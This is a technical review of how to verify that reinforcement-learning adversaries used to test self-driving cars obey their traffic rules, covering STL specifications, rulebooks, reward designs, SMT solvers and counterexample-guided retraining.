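# Verifying that learned adversarial test agents obey their rules: SMT solvers and counterexample-guided retraining

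## What is a learned adversarial test agent, and which rules must it obey?

A learned adversarial test agent is a program that controls one participant in a simulated scene, usually a car, and has learned by trial and error to make another participant fail. Engineers use such agents to look for faults in self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems. Much of the literature calls the vehicle under test the "ego" vehicle. The adversarial agent is also called the "ado". The agent succeeds when the vehicle under test breaks its specification, for instance by running into the car ahead. A run in which this happens is called a failure trace.

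Most tools that look for failures search for a fixed script in which, for example, the lead car brakes at second three and accelerates at second five. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a script may stop working after a small change to the software of the vehicle under test, and that a full new search takes too long to run before every small update. A learned agent reacts to what it observes, so it has some chance of coping with the change. In a toy chase on a four-by-four grid, their trained agent caught its target from 163 of 240 starting positions, while random pursuers managed about 10 per cent. Without further training, the same agent succeeded from 70 per cent of starting positions on a five-by-five grid. On a ten-by-ten grid it succeeded from only 9 per cent, though random play hardly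 ever worked there.

Learned test agents are useful more because they can react to the system under test and be reused than because of how many failures they find. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) placed a learned adversary in front of a group of cars, where it had to cause a crash among them while staying safe itself. On a multi-lane highway, it produced about 155 failures per 1,000 samples, compared with 118 for cross-entropy search, an established sampling method. In a single-lane platoon, it produced 104, compared with 528 for cross-entropy search.

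It also depends on the adversary obeying its rules. If the lead car on a motorway may drive backwards, no cruise control can keep a safe distance, and the adversary will find a crash almost at once. Qin and colleagues use this example to show how an environment with too much freedom makes the search for faults trivial. Engineers learn nothing about their cruise control from such a crash.

Other ways of generating tests face the same difficulty. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates dangerous traffic scenes with diffusion models, which learn from recorded driving, instead of reinforcement learning. It also generates a response to each attack for the vehicle under test, to show that the attack is avoidable and a failure is therefore meaningful. Avoidability is a different requirement from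 obeying rules, since a car can cut in at a legal speed and still leave no room to brake. But rules are easier to write down in advance, and they are what Qin and colleagues impose.

### How the agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at each time step, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many simulated runs, it learns which actions bring in the most reward in the long term. When the adversary is a lead car, the state consists of the gap between the cars and their two speeds, and the action is one of three accelerations. The simplest method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry q(x, a), called a Q-value, for every state x and action a. The Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state x and acts well from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry towards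 the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. During training, the agent sometimes picks a random action to explore. After training, it follows the greedy policy, always taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. If the table would be too large, a neural network computes the Q-values from the state instead.

Training produces a fixed function from states to actions. It always returns the same action for the same state, so it makes sense to try to prove things about it. But nothing in the training procedure refers to a speed limit or a red light. Somebody has to state the rules precisely and then build them into the reward.

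### Rules as formulas

Qin and colleagues state the rules in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for describing how real-valued quantities change over time. Its smallest formulas are inequalities, such as "speed is below 45 km/h". Larger formulas combine these using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time. "Always", written G, requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, as a speed limit does. "Eventually", written F, requires it to hold at some moment. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the point where another comes true. In *Automatic Testing with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, their slides for a 2020 workshop, Qin, Arechiga and colleagues give an example of "eventually": if the driver presses the brake pedal, deceleration follows within 0.1 seconds.

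An STL formula is true or false of a given run, but it also has a robustness, a number for how far the run is from the boundary between the two. The recipe on the slides is short. For an inequality, take the difference between the two sides. For "and" and for "always", take the smallest value that occurs. For "or" and for "eventually", take the largest. Here is a run of five steps, one second apart, under a limit of 45 km/h:

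| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 38 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 43 |
| Limit minus speed | 7 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The rule is "always below 45", so its robustness is the smallest number in the bottom row, −2. The negative sign means that the run breaks the rule, and the size means that it does so by 2 km/h. If the car had been going 44 km/h at step four, the robustness would have been 1 and the run would have passed with 1 km/h to spare. If we instead evaluate "eventually above 45", every sign in the bottom row flips, the robustness is the largest value, 2, and the formula is true. The two results are consistent because "always below 45" fails exactly when "eventually at or above 45" holds.

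Zeng and colleagues (2026) still use the same minimum and maximum rules, but they divide each inequality by a typical scale for its quantity, so that distances in metres and speeds in metres per second are comparable within the same minimum.

Robustness doesn't measure how long a violation lasts. A car that drives at 47 km/h for all five steps also scores −2. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no check on an adversary, because both runs break the rule, but it matters a good deal when judging which of two violations is worse.

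### Rules that outrank other rules

Rulebooks are meant to rank violations. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They define a rule as a function that assigns each possible outcome a number for the degree of violation, where zero means full compliance. Their example is a speed limit of 45 km/h. They advise against scoring it as simply kept or broken, and suggest using the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. On the first measure, the run in the table scores one second and the car that holds 47 km/h throughout scores five. On the second, the scores are 2 and 10.

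A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with an order of priority. If a car can no longer stop in front of an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line, it crosses, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranking rule less. No number of violations of lower-ranking rules can therefore outweigh a violation of a higher-ranking one.

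The order may leave some rules unranked against each other. Censi and colleagues describe a car with a blockage ahead, which can squeeze past within its lane or swing wide across the lane boundary. Their example rulebook puts "don't choose a blocked path" at the top and leaves "keep your distance from obstacles" and "stay in your lane" unranked against each other. Both manoeuvres then rank above driving into the blockage, but neither ranks above the other. This gap is deliberate and lets the developers decide. If a regulator later wants lane-keeping to come first, adding that one priority determines which manoeuvre is preferred without changing the other priorities. Two rules can also share a rank, which is different from being unranked, and developers may then merge them into one, for example as a weighted sum.

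Qin and colleagues adopted the idea of a priority order, crediting nuTonomy on the slides, but used it differently. Censi and colleagues were specifying the car they wanted to build, which has to pick the least bad option even when every option is bad. They say explicitly that they have no concept of infeasibility. A test adversary doesn't have to cause a crash on any particular occasion, so its rules can be absolute, and a failure it causes counts only if it kept all of them. The priorities matter during training, when the agent still breaks rules and the reward has to reflect which breach is worst.

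### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver is a program that takes a logical formula about numbers and other data and tries to decide whether any assignment of values makes it true. Suppose the formula combines three conditions: a car's speed v is at most 45, its speed can rise in the next second by an amount a between 0 and 2, and v + a exceeds 45. This formula is satisfiable, since v = 44 and a = 2 meet all three conditions. If the limit on v is lowered from 45 to 43, no values of v and a work, so the formula is unsatisfiable. According to Microsoft's guide to its solver Z3, the corresponding outputs are "sat" and "unsat", and after "sat" the user can ask for the values that make the formula true. The solver can also return "unknown" if it cannot decide. To prove that a rule holds, one gives the solver a formula describing a violation. If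 the result is "unsat", no violation is possible at any of the infinitely many speeds in the range, which no number of simulated runs could establish. SMT-LIB, the initiative behind the common input language for these solvers, lists software verification as their traditional use and planning, model checking and automated test generation as newer ones. To check a learned adversary, the formula must also describe its policy, which takes substantial work if the policy is a neural network.

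### Three driving cases

Qin and colleagues tried their adversaries in three situations in the driving simulator CARLA. Each situation has a specification for the vehicle under test and rules for the adversary. In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and T is the length of the run.

| Case | Vehicle under test | Adversarial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car | `G[0,T] (d ≥ d_safe)` | `G (v_min ≤ v_ado ≤ v_lim)` |
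| Lane change | `G[0,T] (d2 ≥ d_safe)` | `d_long > d_safe` |
| Yellow light | `¬F[0,T] (red ∧ −δ ≤ p_ego ≤ 0)` | `G[0,T] (v_ado < v_lim)` and `¬F[0,T] (red ∧ −δ ≤ p_ado ≤ 0)` |

In the lead-car case, both cars drive in a single lane with the adversary in front. The vehicle under test has an adaptive cruise control, which sets the throttle from the gap d and the difference in speed. The vehicle must keep d at or above d_safe, which is 4.7 metres from front bumper to front bumper. Since the car is 4.54 metres long, a smaller gap amounts to a collision. The adversary must always keep its speed v_ado between a minimum of 0.1 and the speed limit v_lim. The minimum rules out both reversing and stopping. This is the simplest of the three cases because the adversary's rule only bounds one quantity.

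The lane change takes place on a two-lane highway. The adversary starts in the left lane and merges right, and the vehicle under test brakes hard when it predicts that the sideways gap will become too small. The adversary's specification concerns d2, the straight-line distance between the cars. The adversary must be ahead of the vehicle under test when it merges, because otherwise it could ram that vehicle from the side every time.

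The formula for this rule, however, has no "always" in front, and by the usual convention an STL formula without a time operator applies only to the first instant of the run. Qin and colleagues also label it a rule about the initial position. Read that way, it does not stop an adversary from starting ahead, dropping back and then ramming the vehicle under test. Adding "always" would not work with this threshold. The straight-line distance d2 is never smaller than its lengthwise part d_long, so an adversary that kept d_long above d_safe throughout would also keep d2 above d_safe, and the vehicle under test could never fail. A weaker rule, such as `G (d_long > 0)`, would keep the adversary in front for the whole run and still allow a failure.

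In the yellow-light case, the adversary drives towards a traffic light ahead of the vehicle under test. The light is yellow at the start, when the adversary is 30 metres away, and turns red two seconds later. Each car's position p is its signed distance to the stopping point, and the intersection runs from 0 to −δ. Neither car may be in the intersection while the light is red. The adversary that Qin and colleagues trained gets through on yellow, which requires an average speed of more than 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The vehicle under test follows at a proper distance but brakes too late and is in the intersection when the light turns red. The method is meant to find failures like this, in which the adversary breaks no rules and the fault lies in how the following car decides when to brake.

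Here too, the formulas don't match the wording of the rules. Qin and colleagues describe the adversary's rules as not running the red light and not driving backwards. But the formula for "not driving backwards" is an upper limit on speed, which a reversing car satisfies because its speed is negative. A solver would therefore certify a car that breaks the rule. Such mismatches do no visible harm in a paper about training, where somebody can watch the runs and see whether the behaviour looks reasonable, but they would matter a great deal in a proof, which covers only the formula as written.

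### The problem and the 2020 proposal

All three cases are instances of one problem. The vehicle under test has a specification ψ, and the adversarial agent has rules φ. The task is to find a policy for the agent such that the agent's part of the run satisfies φ while the vehicle's part violates ψ. If there are several adversarial agents, each must satisfy its own rules. Chang and colleagues use the same construction, requiring that some other car's safety condition eventually fails while the adversary's own condition always holds.

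A single run in which the vehicle under test crashes is enough to show that it can crash, but even a thousand runs cannot show that the adversary always obeys its rules. Qin and colleagues need to show both, because they define the policies they seek as ones that guarantee that the agent's states satisfy φ. In each of their three cases, the adversaries caused a failure in more than half of the reported episodes, which shows that they can cause failures but not that they always satisfy φ.

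In February 2020, Qin, Aréchiga, Best and Deshmukh ended an earlier version of their paper with a plan to explore using an SMT solver to check that the adversarial agents satisfy their constraints, and to use the solver in a counterexample-guided retraining process if the agents did not. The plan seems to describe a loop in which the solver searches for a situation where the trained agent breaks a rule. If none exists, the agent passes. If the solver finds one, training resumes using that situation, and the solver checks the new policy. From here on, "counterexample" means only a state or run in which the adversarial agent breaks its own rules, although Qin and colleagues also use the word for what this report calls failure traces.

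The plan is a single sentence that does not specify how to encode the policy, model the other cars or carry out the retraining, and no experiment accompanied it. Qin and colleagues' slides from the same year give their goal as "To build an evil AI and hire it as a consultant" and list other plans, including a bank of learning algorithms to choose from and adversaries that carry over to new scenarios. Neither the 2021 version of the paper nor the version published in 2023 mentions the solver. In the 2023 version, Qin and colleagues list a way of constructing the reward among their contributions, and write that it guarantees that the adversary's constraints hold.

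## Why does training not guarantee that the agent obeys?

For training to guarantee obedience, the reward function would have to rank every run that keeps the rules above every run that breaks one, and training would have to produce the best possible policy under that ranking. Qin and colleagues have published two reward designs for their adversaries. The later one gets the ranking almost entirely right, but neither ensures that the trained agent comes close to the best possible policy.

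### Fining each broken rule

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the earlier design. This is the paper whose February 2020 version ends with the SMT proposal. At every time step, the adversary receives an amount λ_g if the vehicle under test has failed and pays a fine λ_i for each rule i that it has broken:

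`r = λ_g · f − Σ λ_i · b_i`

Here f is 1 if the vehicle under test has failed and 0 otherwise, and b_i is 1 if the adversary has broken rule i and 0 otherwise. The formula printed in the paper has its signs reversed. It penalizes the agent for each rule it keeps and, with the goal defined as in the lead-car case, rewards it for missing the goal. The sentence below the printed formula describes the version given here, so the reversal is probably a notation error.

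To stop the agent from breaking a rule to cause a crash, Qin and colleagues require the smallest penalty to exceed N · λ_g, where N is the maximum number of steps in a run and λ_g is the reward for each step at the goal. The agent can earn at most N · λ_g, by reaching its goal at the first step and holding it to the end, so a single penalty exceeds any possible gain. The total reward is therefore negative for any run that breaks a rule and never negative for a run that breaks none.

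In the lead-car experiment, the goal reward is 10 and both fines are 100. With these numbers, the condition holds only for runs of fewer than 10 steps. The 2023 version of the paper reports testing the same case with runs of 20 steps, for which the fine would need to exceed 200. Suppose the adversary drops below its minimum speed for one step of such a run, and this keeps the vehicle under test too close for the next 15 steps. The adversary earns 15 × 10 − 100 = 50, while a run with no violation and no failure earns nothing.

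Whether this can happen depends on how the program evaluates the rule. If the agent is fined only at the step where its speed is out of bounds, the sum is correct. But an "always" rule stays false once it has been broken, and if the agent is therefore fined again at every later step, its fines far exceed its gains. The paper's definition can be read either way. The condition on the fines is thus sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that the trained agent breaks the rule.

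The fines also reproduce the rulebook's order of priority only loosely. Qin and colleagues ask for larger fines on more important rules but don't say how much larger. If two minor rules carry fines of 100 each and a major one carries 150, an agent that must break either both minor rules or the major one is fined less for breaking the major one. To preserve the rulebook's order, each fine would have to exceed the total fines the agent could incur for breaking lower-ranking rules over a whole run, and the numbers grow quickly. With 20 steps and two rules in the lowest group, the lowest fine is just over 200 and the next one has to be more than 8,000.

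### Ranking whole runs

From the 2021 version on, Qin and colleagues reward the agent only at the end of a run instead of at every step. If the agent has kept all its rules, its reward is the robustness of the failure, so a worse failure gives a higher reward. If it has broken any rules, only the most important broken rule counts. The reward is then −M · ρ_max, where M is the number of rules that rank no higher than that one, and ρ_max is a cap on the size of all robustness values.

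This invented example has a cap of 10 and three rules. The ban on running a red light ranks highest, followed by the ban on reversing and then the speed limit.

| Run | M | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all rules, vehicle under test fails by 2 | – | 2 |
| Keeps all rules, vehicle under test stays safe by 3 | – | −3 |
| Breaks only the speed limit | 1 | −10 |
| Reverses | 2 | −20 |
| Runs the red light | 3 | −30 |
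| Breaks all three rules | 3 | −30 |

This formula also needs a correction. The paper prints the penalty as −M · ρ_min but elsewhere defines ρ_min as the negative of ρ_max, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The formula is correct if ρ_min is a positive number, as the proof of the next result requires.

Qin and colleagues prove that if two runs both break rules, the one whose worst breach concerns the less important rule earns more reward, because M is smaller for that rule. Their lemma doesn't compare runs that break a rule with runs that keep them all, but the cap on robustness settles that comparison, since an obedient run earns at least −ρ_max and a disobedient one earns at most −ρ_max. The two can tie only if the vehicle under test is so far from failing that its robustness reaches the cap, and the agent breaks only the lowest-ranking rule. Then the agent gains nothing by obeying.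 Otherwise the ranking is correct, and it no longer depends on the length of the run, because the agent receives a single reward at the end.

The agent learns little from each breach, because driving at 46 km/h under a limit of 45 incurs the same penalty as driving at 90. If the agent cuts its speeding from 30 km/h over the limit to 1 km/h over, its reward does not change. The robustness of the speed rule would measure how far the agent is over the limit, and Qin and colleagues already use robustness to measure the failure of the vehicle under test. They call their way of turning formulas into rewards "simplistic" and leave refinements to future work.

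### The best policy and the trained one

In the 2020 version, Qin and colleagues prove a theorem they call completeness, which states that if the adversary can cause a failure within the maximum run length, it will eventually find one. The proof assumes that in every state the adversary picks each available action with at least a small probability ε, so any particular sequence of N actions has a probability of at least ε^N. With three accelerations to choose from, ε is at most 1/3, so for 20 steps the bound is at most about one in 3.5 billion. Their lead-car training with a Q-table covered 488 runs. Many different sequences may lead to a crash, so the real odds are better than the bound. But the theorem would also hold for an adversary that drove at random, and it doesn't address whether the adversary obeys its rules.

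The same assumption rules out obedience during training. Suppose an adversary is travelling at 44 km/h under a limit of 45, and its strongest acceleration would bring it to 46. It must pick that acceleration with a probability of at least ε. If ε is 0.05 and the agent faces such a choice 20 times, it has at least a 64 per cent chance of breaking the limit at least once. Checking this exploring agent with a solver is pointless because a breach is always possible. Only the greedy policy that the agent follows after training could pass.

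The 2023 version contains a theorem that does mention the rules. It assumes that the agent has learned the optimal value function, which gives the discounted reward of the best run from each state. It also assumes that the agent has found a run of length T from some start state x in which it keeps all its rules and makes the vehicle under test fail with robustness τ. Suppose the value of another start state differs from that of x by less than δ, where δ is smaller than γ^T · ρ_max and γ is the discount factor per step. From that state, the agent will again keep all its rules and make the vehicle fail, with a robustness of at least τ − δ/γ^T.

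The proof uses the gap between obedient and disobedient runs. With γ = 0.99 and T = 20, which Qin and colleagues use in one experiment, γ^T is about 0.82. If the cap is 10 and τ is 2, the state x has a value of 1.6, while a state whose best run breaks a rule has a value of −8.2 or lower. The best run from a state with a value close to 1.6 therefore breaks no rule.

But the two states have to be close in value, and start states one metre apart on the road can have very different values. Knowing the optimal value of a new state requires knowing how the best run from there turns out, including whether it breaks a rule. The theorem therefore adds little to the assumption that the agent has already learned the optimum.

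A second theorem allows the learned values to be wrong by up to α in every state. The guaranteed robustness then falls to τ − (2α + β)/γ^T, where β is the largest allowed difference between the learned values of the two start states. Using the theorem requires a proven value for α. Qin and colleagues explain that value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes the value of every state, provides one but does not scale to large state spaces. Q-learning with a table approaches the optimum only in the limit. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, may not converge at all, although they report that it works well in practice. The theorem also deducts 2α only once, although an agent whose values are wrong by up to α can pick an action up to 2α worse than the best one at every step, and these losses can add up over a run.

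Qin and colleagues' lead-car results suggest that the learned values were some way from the optimum. Some start states led to a crash even though no start states with similar values did, which they suggest was because training had not fully converged. They tested the second theorem on between 1,225 and 3,571 start states, and recorded how often the vehicle under test failed but not whether the adversary kept within its speed bounds.

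In the 2020 version, Qin and colleagues wrote that the agent is "not guaranteed to satisfy the dynamic constraints". In the 2023 version, they claim a guarantee for the later reward, but the theorems don't support it. The theorems show that an agent that maximised this reward perfectly would obey wherever it could, apart from the tie described above. The 2020 statement is still accurate for any agent that they trained.

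### What trained adversaries do

For the lead-car case, Qin and colleagues sorted the training runs into four groups, according to whether the adversary reached its goal and whether it kept its rules, and plotted how the number of runs in each group grew. These are the right counts to make, but they don't show whether the finished policy obeys the rules, because the agent was still exploring when they were taken. The pictures of the lane-change case include one run in which the adversary swerves aggressively into the vehicle under test, which they describe as violating traffic rules, and another in which it causes a crash without breaking any.

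The success rates don't separate such runs. In the lane-change case of the 2023 version, Qin and colleagues define success simply as a collision. It is also unclear which rates belong to which case, because the two versions give nearly the same figures for different cases. For the lead car, the 2020 version gives a success rate of 71.7 per cent after 106 runs and 9,116 seconds, with the easier goal of getting the gap below 5.5 metres. For the lane change, the 2023 version gives 71 per cent after 106 runs and 2.53 hours (the same time). The 2020 figures for the lane change also closely match the 2023 figures for the yellow light.

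Other groups write the rules into the reward by hand. In adaptive stress testing, a learning agent searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee and colleagues first used the method in 2015 on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Koren and colleagues applied it to cars and crossing pedestrians in 2018. In 2019, Corso and colleagues added reward terms based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for responsible driving, to favour failures in which the other road users behave responsibly. Qin and colleagues object that hand-made rewards take manual insight to get right. Deriving the reward from formulas avoids the manual work, but with either method the rules affect training only through the reward the agent gets for keeping them.

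*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) gives an example of how a hand-made reward can go wrong. Its adversary is supposed to make the vehicle under test crash while still driving properly. The adversary receives a reward of 1 if only the vehicle under test crashes, 0.5 if both cars crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes and 0 otherwise. Ramming the vehicle under test therefore gets a higher reward than driving lawfully without causing a crash, so more training would only make the agent better at ramming.

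*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) tries to discourage unfair attacks by adding a reward for good driving. The adversary starts as a copy of the vehicle under test, and both drive on a simulated two-lane highway. Its reward is the sum of two terms, one for speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, the other for approaching and hitting the vehicle under test. The adversary caused collisions in 95 per cent of test runs, compared with 39 per cent for random driving. It did so partly by slowing down in front of the vehicle under test, despite the reward for speed. In a sum, a large enough gain in one term can always make up for a loss in another. When Doreste and colleagues retrained the vehicle under test against this adversary, it avoided every collision by dropping to its minimum speed, so the crashes were avoidable. They did not measure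 whether the adversary had driven lawfully. The cars started only 0.5 to 2 metres apart, which may explain why even random driving caused so many crashes.

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what an adversary learns when its reward contains no rules. Giamattei and colleagues repeated an experiment by Haq and colleagues, in which a learning agent controls the car ahead, a pedestrian and the weather. They tested TransFuser, a neural driving system, on three routes in the CARLA simulator. Each method had four hours per route, and they ran each one 20 times.

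Haq and colleagues had found that their agent caused more violations than random actions did. The replication traced this advantage to a software setting that ignored the collision sensors when judging the random actions. With the sensors on, the two were practically equal:

| Route | Learned agent, average violations | Random actions, average violations |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 |
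| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 |

The agent used a Q-table in which each state consisted of 19 quantities, most of them continuous. It hardly ever met the same state twice, so it could learn almost nothing and couldn't learn to avoid fines.

Giamattei and colleagues then trained a deep Q-network only to make the vehicle under test collide with the car ahead. It caused about twice as many collisions as random actions on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer than random actions on the left turn. The agent received 1,000,000 for a collision and, at every step, a reward of at most 100, equal to the inverse of the distance between the cars. On the left turn, it learned to reduce the distance rather than cause collisions. Giamattei and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of collisions in training, which led the agent to prefer the small reward it received at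 every step. A fine, however large, likewise shapes the agent's behaviour only if the agent has incurred it often enough to learn what leads to it.

The agent's driving was far from lawful. It learned to steer back towards the vehicle under test and, on the straight and right-turn routes, to crash into obstacles on the right, which left the tail of its car sticking out into the lane. This kind of crash was the most common source of failures on every route. In the remaining failures, the lead car braked and stopped in the lane. Each time, the vehicle under test ran into the stationary car.

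Giamattei and colleagues don't assign blame for these collisions. TransFuser arguably deserves some of it, since a self-driving car should stop for a wreck ahead. But an adversary that obeyed the minimum speed from Qin and colleagues' lead-car case couldn't have used either trick. The engineers would then have learned how TransFuser handles a moving car, which is the usual purpose of a lead-car test.

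More recent generators of dangerous traffic scenes check the adversary's path after producing it. They mostly select or construct whole trajectories instead of training a policy, so their figures don't apply directly to reinforcement learning, but they do include counts of breaches. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a collision and predicts backwards how the adversary could have got there. It rejects a path if the adversary hardly moves and seems to lie in wait, or if it turns implausibly sharply. These are checks for realism, not for traffic law. In a comparison of two versions of the system with three earlier generators on 500 recorded scenes, the adversaries collided with traffic other than their target at rates between 26 and 39 per cent, and Adv-BMT itself had the highest rate. Its filter doesn't check for these collisions, although most rulebooks would treat a ban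 on them as one of the most important rules.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *KG-ASG*, check more. Their system chooses from 32 candidate trajectories, and they added a rule checker because a generator without one can achieve false successes by leaving its lane or the road, accelerating abnormally or crashing several cars at once. They measured the effect of two groups of constraints, one for traffic rules and one for physical limits:

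| Constraints | Attack success | Excessive acceleration | Excessive sideways acceleration | Leaving the road | Signal violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 58.8% | 25.4% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Traffic rules only | 92.6% | 89.8% | 20.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Physical limits only | 84.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Both | 92.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Enforcing both groups of constraints reduced attack success by less than four percentage points. However, attacks succeeded more often with both groups than with the physical limits alone. An additional filter shouldn't raise the success rate, so the versions probably differ in more than their constraints.

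With only the traffic rules in force, the share of cases with excessive acceleration rose from 58.8 to 89.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain that the traffic rules allow aggressive trajectories as long as they are legal. If a designer adds rules one at a time, each new rule may therefore make breaches of another more frequent. Even with both groups of rules, 13 per cent of cases showed excessive acceleration and 19.4 per cent excessive sideways acceleration. Wang and colleagues describe their constraints as hard gates that reject any scenario that fails them, so the gates presumably use looser thresholds than the measurements do.

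## What exactly must be proved, and against which vehicles?

In the 2020 version of their paper, Qin and colleagues mention the SMT solver a second time, in their review of earlier work. There they write that the loop would continue "until a formal proof can be obtained", but they don't state the theorem. "The adversary obeys its rules" can be a claim about one run or about the policy. A run is a finite record, which either satisfies the rules φ or breaks them. The policy produces a different run for every start state and every way the vehicle under test might drive, and a claim about the policy covers all of these runs:

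`for all x0 in X0, all e in E, all w in W: the run of π from x0 under e and w satisfies φ`

Here π is the trained policy and X0 is the set of start states. E contains the behaviours that the proof allows for the vehicle under test, and W contains the allowed errors between the adversary's car and its mathematical model. Smaller sets make the proof easier but the theorem weaker. If the sets are too large, no policy can pass. For example, if X0 includes a start at 60 km/h under a limit of 45 km/h, every policy fails because the adversary has broken its rule before it makes a decision.

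*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) states a claim of this form for a taxiing aircraft and a rover. The claim is that, with a fixed controller, the system stays out of a set of failure states at every moment up to a time limit, whatever the sensing errors and outside disturbances. Applying this to a test adversary requires swapping the usual roles, so that the adversary's policy is the controller, the vehicle under test is a disturbance, and the failure states are those in which the adversary breaks a rule.

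### When checking each run is enough

To check whether a test agent obeyed its rules in a single failure trace, an engineer needs only a monitor, a program that evaluates the rules on a recorded run, and not a proof about the policy. Zeng and colleagues use this kind of check to accept or reject each scene they generate.

Monitors also work for a fairly large set of rules. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs. It also notes that an unfinished run can leave the verdict open. If a car crashes halfway through a turn, nobody can say whether it would have completed the turn lawfully. This matters for adversaries because their successful runs usually end in a crash. An "always" rule can still be checked, since any breach that counts happened before the crash. An "eventually" rule, such as returning to the lane after overtaking,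 may still be open when the run ends, so the designer has to give the rule a deadline or decide beforehand how to count open cases.

The claim about the policy matters when engineers reuse the adversary. New software in the vehicle under test can lead the adversary into states it has not encountered before, and its good record against the old version is weak evidence of how it will behave there. A monitor can check the new runs too, but it can only discard the unlawful ones, which may waste many runs. Smirnova and colleagues tested ordinary driving planners that had no explicit access to the rules, and these obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of tests. Training one of them further on lawful drives raised its rate from 5.9 to 72.3 per cent. The scenarios were designed to encourage violations, and some of the failures were failures to arrive, but an adversary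 trained to cause crashes might break the rules even more often than these planners did.

Using the adversary to train another system requires more care. The vehicle that Doreste and colleagues retrained learned to drive at its minimum speed. If an adversary's attacks are unlawful, the retrained vehicle may become timid in response to behaviour it would rarely meet on the road. A monitor could remove the unlawful runs afterwards, but many learning algorithms, including Q-learning, update during the run. On a test track, where the adversary drives a real car, a monitor that only records breaches is too late to prevent them.

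A proof also changes what a lack of failures means. Suppose 1,000 runs produce no lawful failure, but the adversary broke its rules in 900 of them. Then only 100 runs tested the vehicle as intended. If the adversary is proved to obey its rules, all 1,000 do. They still don't show that the vehicle is safe, because a different lawful adversary might have made it fail.

### Which vehicles the proof has to cover

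Each clause in Zeng and colleagues' scenario language names the agent it may change and the agents whose states it may read. The same labels are useful for sorting an adversary's rules, because a rule usually needs an assumption about another car if it reads that car's state, but can hold against any vehicle if it reads only the adversary's own state.

The speed rule from the lead-car case is of the easy kind. In a simple model, the adversary's next speed is its present speed plus the chosen acceleration times the length of the step. The policy does look at the gap and at the follower's speed when it chooses, but the proof can let both take any value. If the next speed stays within bounds for all of them, the adversary obeys in front of every possible follower, including software that nobody has written yet. (This holds up to the moment of impact. A car hit from behind speeds up whatever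 its policy does.)

If the follower is left unconstrained, the proof can fail on a counterexample that no simulation would produce. For example, the adversary's policy may choose badly when the gap is two metres and the follower is travelling at 200 km/h, because training never included such a state. One can retrain the adversary on the counterexample anyway, or exclude such states and justify the exclusion.

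The lane-change rule, "stay ahead of the vehicle under test", is harder. Its formula covers only the initial position, so it restricts the start states and requires no proof about the policy. In their prose, however, Qin and colleagues say the adversary should "always" be in front, and the 2021 version adds "when it tries to merge". Whether the rule holds throughout the merge depends on what the other driver does.

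Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the adversary is 10 metres ahead, and it holds its speed for the three seconds that the merge takes. If the vehicle under test accelerates at 2 m/s², it gains 9 metres and is still a metre behind. At 3 m/s² it gains 13.5 metres and ends up in front. Whether the policy keeps the rule therefore depends on the vehicle it is tested against. One can prove that the adversary stays ahead during this merge if the vehicle under test never accelerates harder than 2 m/s². Over a run of 20 seconds, the vehicle could gain 400 metres at that acceleration, so the proof would also need a bound on its speed. The wording "when it tries to merge" is easier to satisfy, because an adversary that has been overtaken can keep the rule by staying in its lane.

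Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe this conditional form as a fundamental pattern in many specifications, where the system assumes some properties and guarantees others in turn. Choosing the assumption is the difficult part. For cooperating agents, the natural choice is to assume that the other agent meets its own specification. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes this assumption for two agents. Each agent's guarantee must hold against any unknown policy of the other agent that satisfies that other agent's specification with at least a stated probability.

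This assumption is a poor fit for a test adversary. The vehicle under test breaks its specification in every failure trace, so a guarantee that depends on its good behaviour over the whole run would not apply to the runs that engineers want to use. A step-by-step version, in which the adversary obeys its rules for as long as the vehicle under test has met its specification, would hold only until the moment of failure. Physical limits are a better basis. The maximum acceleration, braking and speed of the vehicle under test don't depend on the quality of its software, and a monitor can confirm in each run that the vehicle stayed within them.

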